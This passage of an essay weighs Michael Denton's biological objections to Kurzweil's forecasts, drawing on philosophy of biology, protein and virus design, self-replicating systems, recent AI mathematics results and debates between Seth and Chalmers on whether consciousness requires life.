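Three years later, Kurzweil reworked the reply as "The Criticism from Holism", part of a long chapter answering critics in *The Singularity Is Near*. He left out the jet engine, the software viruses and the passage on consciousness. The new version is almost entirely about design and does not answer Denton's forecast that computers will lack conscious self-reflection. The cuts do not mean that Kurzweil had changed his mind, since the book discusses genetic algorithms and consciousness elsewhere.

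He also made his timetable more definite. In 2002 he had expected genetic algorithms to match the complexity of human intelligence within a few decades, and in 2005 he said "about two decades". The most complex genetic algorithms of the time used codes of tens of thousands of bits. He put the design information in the human genome at thirty to one hundred million bytes, or several hundred million bits. The gap is roughly ten-thousandfold, so to close it in two decades the codes would have to double in length about every eighteen months. But a longer code does not guarantee a better design. It also gives the program far more possibilities to search, a difficulty that code length does not measure.

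Kurzweil's reply is harder to follow because he changed his wording. In 2002 he described genetic algorithms and similar methods as "top-down", which matched the approach Denton had asked for. In 2005 he called them "bottom-up". The new label suits methods in which a design emerges from many small changes, but in the same section he also uses it for the component-by-component engineering that Denton had criticised.

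Kurzweil also updated his figures on protein folding. He estimated that modelling the forces between atoms would take about a hundred trillion calculations per second, and noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached seventy trillion in late 2004. By his estimate, computers were close to the necessary speed, but these figures do not cover how long a simulation would have to run or whether its model of the forces would be accurate enough.

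Denton had written that nobody can predict an organism's form from its genes. Kurzweil called this "essentially correct" and said one also needs to know the design of the ribosome and the other molecules that put the genes to work. He thought this added little to the total information. His stronger point is that engineers do not have to fold proteins to reproduce what a brain does. Neural implants, which fold no proteins, were already working inside people's brains. The implants replace only small functions and rely on the living brain around them, but they show that a part does not have to be organic to do some of the brain's work.

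### From proteins to minds

Denton opens by granting that if organisms are like machines, there is no serious ground for doubting spiritual machines. He then concludes that there is such a ground because organisms are unlike machines, which does not follow. Birds differ from aircraft in many important ways, yet both fly. Even if Denton is right about organisms, he has removed only one argument for Kurzweil's forecast, the one that treats human beings as existing examples of conscious machines.

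The claim that organisms are not machines also has support from outside this dispute. Nicholson (2013) criticises the machine conception of the organism in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, a work in the philosophy of biology. A reader could accept this criticism and still expect computers to become conscious, if consciousness does not depend on the features that distinguish organisms from machines.

Denton's evidence about engineering has a similar limit. Kurzweil objected that if a technical feat has not been achieved so far, that is "not a strong argument that it never will be." Failure is better evidence of impossibility when many people have tried for a long time and a known principle explains why they failed. Denton offers reciprocal formation as the principle, but it explains only why making finished parts and then assembling them fails. It does not rule out making, as cells do, a chain that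 folds by itself, or searching for a whole design at once.

A more modest version of Denton's argument would be that if engineers cannot match a protein or a single cell, they are unlikely to match a mind. This assumes that engineers have to master the powers of life in the order in which nature acquired them. By 2002 they had already departed from that order, since Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion but could not grow, heal or reproduce.

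Among living things, the ability to reproduce or regenerate also does not go together with consciousness. Stentor regenerates far better than a human being does, but few people would credit it with self-reflection. Mules normally cannot reproduce, and adult human brains replace few of their lost neurons, but neither fact is a reason to deny that mules and people are conscious. The failure to build a machine that copies or repairs itself is therefore weak evidence about whether a machine could have a mind.

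Denton also needs the premise that consciousness depends on the kind of wholeness that organisms have. A participant in the 2002 ISCID chat, who gave his name only as Chris, offered something close to it. He argued that consciousness is unified, while the components of a machine remain separate and affect one another only through outside laws. He asked how anyone could build that unity from parts. Kurzweil replied that there is no clear boundary between biological and nonbiological systems, and that machines with enough in common with human biology would share its unity.

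This exchange is closer to the question of consciousness than Denton's examples are, but it does not supply the missing premise. The parts of a protein hold one another in shape, yet nobody thinks a protein has experiences. If some other kind of wholeness produces consciousness in a brain, Denton would have to say what it is and why no artefact could have it.

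## Denton's place among the critics, and what later evidence shows

Kurzweil's critics disagreed with one another as well as with him. The table compares all the contributors on three questions.

| Contributor | Is nature all there is? | Can machines match human intelligence? | Can an artefact be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Yes, though he finds "transcendence" in its patterns | Yes, within decades | People will believe so, but no test can prove it |
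| Searle | Yes | Not stated | Yes, with the brain's causal powers, but not just by running a program |
| Denton | Not stated | No, they will only calculate fast | Not a computer; not stated for other artefacts |
| Ray | Yes | Perhaps, if it evolves in a form of its own | Not ruled out, since consciousness arises from matter |
| Dembski | No | Doubtful | Not if it is only a machine |
| Gilder and Richards | No | Not without free choice | Not by computation alone |

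Denton argues from the way organisms are put together. Searle's objection concerns symbols and their meaning, and Dembski's main objection depends on theism, so a reader who finds the Chinese Room unconvincing and does not believe in God could still accept Denton's case. Thomas Ray also draws on biology, but he uses it to recommend a different route to machine intelligence.

Denton's objection is also the easiest to test, because researchers can try to design a protein, whereas no experiment could show whether symbols mean anything to the computer that handles them.

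### Denton and Paley's watch

Denton had once defended the analogy that his chapter attacks. The English clergyman William Paley argued in 1802 that a watch found on a heath must have had a maker, and that living things, being even more intricate, must have had one too. David Hume had already raised the main difficulty with this argument. As Pigliucci and Boudry (2010) recount in *Why Machine-Information Metaphors are Bad for Science and Science Education*, a character in his *Dialogues* compares the world to an animal or a plant. This comparison is imperfect, but no more so than the comparison with a machine, and it suggests that the world arose through something like reproduction, without a designer.

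In *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985), Denton argued that molecular biology and computing had answered Hume. In a passage that Shema Yisrael's *Hume's Critique of the "Argument from Design"* reprints, he wrote that the analogy between organisms and machines "has at last become convincing". Biochemists were finding devices in the cell that resembled modern technology, and he concluded that inferring a designer was a sound induction.

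The biochemist Michael Behe later built the best-known argument for intelligent design on the same analogy. Behe compares certain systems in the cell to a mousetrap, which catches nothing if any part is missing. He too considers Hume's objection out of date. Pigliucci and Boudry report that both Behe and Dembski have approvingly quoted a description of the cell as a factory full of protein machines. So Dembski was using the machine analogy to argue for a designer while Denton, a Fellow of the same institute, was attacking it.

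Denton acknowledged the difficulty in 2002, writing that Paley's argument would have to be reconsidered if organisms are not machines. This understates the difficulty. Paley infers a watchmaker from the likeness between organisms and machines, so Hume's objection stands if Denton's chapter is right.

Denton could make the concession because he already located purpose in the laws of nature, so nobody had to assemble organisms part by part. *Nature's Destiny*, published in the year of the Telecosm panel, argues that the laws of the universe are finely tuned for life. Korthof (1998), in *From the impossibility of evolution to the inevitability of evolution*, points out that this implies biological evolution, which Denton had attacked in 1985. According to a reader's summary, Denton's autobiographical essay, *An Anti-Darwinian Intellectual Journey* (2006), describes a religious childhood, a loss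 of faith at medical school and a later belief in matter that organises itself.

Denton develops this idea in his later books. In *Evolution: Still a Theory in Crisis* (Discovery Institute Press, 2016), he argues that natural law produces the basic forms of life much as it produces the shapes of crystals. In *The structuralist heresy* (Freethought Blogs, 2016), a developmental biologist accused him of distorting structuralism, the school of biology he takes the idea from. Denton's book has chapters on proteins, feathers, limbs and the origin of language, but none on computers.

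Denton returned to the comparison with machines in an academic review of the cell, which argues that six decades of molecular biology had neither reproduced the distinctive properties of living cells in a mechanical system nor explained them by analysing their parts. No later work by him on AI has surfaced. The closest is a letter to Mind Matters about a proposal to breed cleverer people by selecting embryos. Denton thought the proposal would fail because genes that affect the brain also affect much else. This applies his old argument about parts and wholes to human intelligence.

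### The case against the machine analogy without design

Philosophers of biology have since made a stronger case that organisms are not machines. Nicholson argues that a machine serves the purposes of its maker or user, while an organism's activity keeps the organism itself going. The pump in an air conditioner helps the machine run, and the machine in turn serves its owner, whereas an elephant's heart serves only the elephant.

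Nicholson also gives a better example than Denton's proteins of a whole shaping its parts. In the 1940s an experimenter bred newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes, which gave them fewer but larger cells. The kidney duct normally has three to five cells around its circumference. In embryos with five sets, one to three cells stretched to form a duct of the same size. By contrast, a clock built with wheels twice as large would either be larger or not work.

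A machine also survives being switched off, whereas an organism has to keep rebuilding itself and falls apart if it stops. None of this requires a vital force or a designer. Nicholson thinks the contrast undermines intelligent design, because it is reasonable to infer an outside maker from a machine but not from a system that produces itself.

He can also explain why biologists have learned so much by treating organisms as machines, which Denton's chapter leaves unexplained. A heart or a ribosome, considered alone, does serve something outside itself, the organism. So the method works well on the parts, and biologists go wrong only when they conclude that the whole is a machine too.

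In *The machine conception of the organism in development and evolution*, Nicholson (2014) extends the criticism to the idea that genes are a program. Software can move from one computer to another because it is independent of the hardware. He argues that this division makes no sense for an embryo, which produces itself as it develops. If the same holds for brains, Kurzweil's plan to move a mind into a computer faces a serious problem, but Nicholson's argument is about development.

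Pigliucci and Boudry also question the blueprint metaphor that many biologists use for the genome. Some 30,000 genes cannot specify the position and type of every cell in a human body. Instead, each cell responds to signals from its surroundings, which helps embryos withstand damage that would stop an ordinary program. Part of their evidence comes from computer science, where programmers have imitated embryonic development to produce designs that tolerate faults and evolve faster. So familiar machines are more brittle than organisms, but engineers can narrow the gap.

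### Designing proteins and viruses

Denton had set engineers the threshold of making a functional protein of 100 amino acids. A year later, *Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy* (Kuhlman et al., 2003) described Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold unknown in nature. The design program alternated between choosing amino acids to suit the shape and adjusting the shape to suit the amino acids. The resulting protein matched the design to within about 1.2 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. Top7 was just short of Denton's length and had no function, but its designers specified the whole protein at once, as he had said engineers would have to.

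Top7 also bears on reciprocal formation. *The Highly Cooperative Folding of Small Naturally Occurring Proteins Is Likely the Result of Natural Selection* (Watters et al., 2007) found that several fragments of Top7 were stable on their own, whereas small natural proteins usually fold all together or not at all. Denton was therefore right that natural proteins are unusually interdependent. But a chain can fold into a definite shape with much less interdependence, and the researchers concluded that natural selection had likely produced the difference. That makes it hard to treat reciprocal formation as a fundamental feature of organic form.

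Yeh and colleagues later designed a protein for its function. Their 2023 paper, *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning*, reports an enzyme of 117 amino acids that gives off light when it acts on a chosen chemical. They tested thousands of designs and found three that worked. The low success rate shows how hard the search is, but the enzyme exceeds Denton's threshold in both length and function.

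Meanwhile, AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, had largely solved the problem of predicting a natural protein's shape from its sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a 2020 contest on unpublished structures, the program's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. If Denton did tell Kurzweil that the problem would take about a decade, he was too optimistic by several years. Kurzweil had expected the solution to come from computers fast enough to model the forces between atoms, but AlphaFold learned from known structures and from related sequences in other species. Its success shows that the dependence of each part on the whole is predictable, which is compatible with Denton's claim that the dependence exists.

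In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) designed virus genomes using models that learn from genomes as a chatbot learns from text. Their template was phiX174, a virus that infects bacteria and has 11 genes in about 5,400 letters of DNA. Several of the genes overlap, so changing one letter can alter two proteins. The team synthesised about 300 complete designs, and 16 produced viruses that could infect and kill *E. coli*. One of these viruses shared only about 93 per cent of its sequence with its nearest known natural relative.

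This meets part of Denton's challenge. The new genomes work, even though their genes depend on one another in the way he thought engineers could not handle. But the models learned from natural viruses and modified an existing design, and the new viruses need living bacteria to reproduce. Nobody has yet designed a free-living cell without starting from a natural one.

### Copying and repair

Software, such as the viruses Kurzweil cited, copies only information and needs a computer it did not make. Engineers can also alter things that already reproduce. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial genome chemically and put it into a cell, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control. Some commentators called this artificial life. Nicholson objects that the genome was a copy of a natural one and that the researchers put it into an existing cell. The cell supplied the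 ribosomes, the membrane and everything else needed to read the DNA.

Kriegman and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, put small clusters of frog cells into a dish of loose cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and some piles grew into new swimming clusters that did the same. A computer search for better shapes found a C-like one, which raised the number of generations from two to four. The clusters' form was partly a human invention, though all their cells came from frogs.

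Machines made of ordinary materials are much further behind. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot made of four motorised cubes that could assemble a copy of itself in a few minutes. The experimenters had to supply finished cubes with motors and electronics, whereas a bacterium starts with sugar and salts. No machine yet makes a working copy of itself from raw materials.

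Engineered materials show a similar gap in self-repair. *Autonomic healing of polymer composites* (White and colleagues, 2001) describes a plastic containing tiny capsules of glue. The capsules broke open when a crack reached them, and the glue restored up to 75 per cent of the material's toughness. The plastic could seal a crack but, unlike Stentor, could not grow back a missing piece. Denton's comparison with the jumbo jet holds as well now as it did in 2002. If engineers did close the gap, Nicholson would say they had made an organism, because his criterion is whether a system maintains itself, whatever its origin.

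### Intelligence in machines that are not alive

Denton's forecast about computers has fared worse than his description of organisms. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

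A second result followed in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026), which presented a faster method for a basic logic problem. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. One of Anthropic's models found the core of the method with no human input.

A defender of Denton could reply that these systems are still only calculating, since every step they take is arithmetic. But in that sense a computer is a calculator whatever it achieves, so the forecast would set no limit on its abilities. If "wonderfully fast calculators" means machines that carry out procedures people have already worked out, the forecast was wrong. People credit mathematicians with intelligence for producing new proofs and algorithms.

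The systems depend heavily on living minds, because they learned from human writing. Mathematics also has an unusually clear measure of success, since a computer can check a proof. Dembski's warning that people have to build knowledge into a search still partly applies. But the machines do not grow, heal or reproduce, so high intelligence does not require these abilities.

### Whether consciousness depends on life

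The other half of Denton's forecast, that computers will lack conscious self-reflection, remains open. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) defends it more carefully in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Seth takes the term "biological naturalism" from Searle but goes further by proposing that life itself matters.

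Seth starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its guesses. The most basic predictions concern the body's own condition, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, because an animal that lets these drift too far will die. He thinks emotions and the sense of being a self grow out of this regulation. He adds that nobody can cleanly separate what a brain computes from what it is, since a neuron's signals are part of the same chemistry that keeps it alive. A program doesn't have to keep itself alive, and it runs equally well on any suitable computer.

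Seth's account gives a reason why the wholeness of organisms should matter to consciousness, which Denton's chapter does not. It also avoids the objection that proteins and single cells are wholes but have no experiences, because Seth claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient.

The philosopher David Chalmers had already answered the general position in *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023). He holds that silicon can support consciousness as well as carbon can, and that what matters is how the units interact. In earlier work he imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person would keep behaving normally and saying that nothing had changed. If consciousness faded along the way, the person would be badly wrong about their own experience while still reasoning well, which Chalmers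 finds hard to believe.

Seth doubts that any chip could do everything a neuron does, because that includes metabolism. This is a good reason to doubt that the experiment could be carried out, but it does not show that metabolism contributes to experience. Seth's theory makes that connection plausible for animals, whose feelings plainly have much to do with their bodies. It gives less reason to think that a mind with no body to regulate would have no experiences.

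Seth's view does not rule out conscious artefacts either. He thinks brain organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a dish, are more plausible candidates for consciousness than language models, although organoids can do far less.
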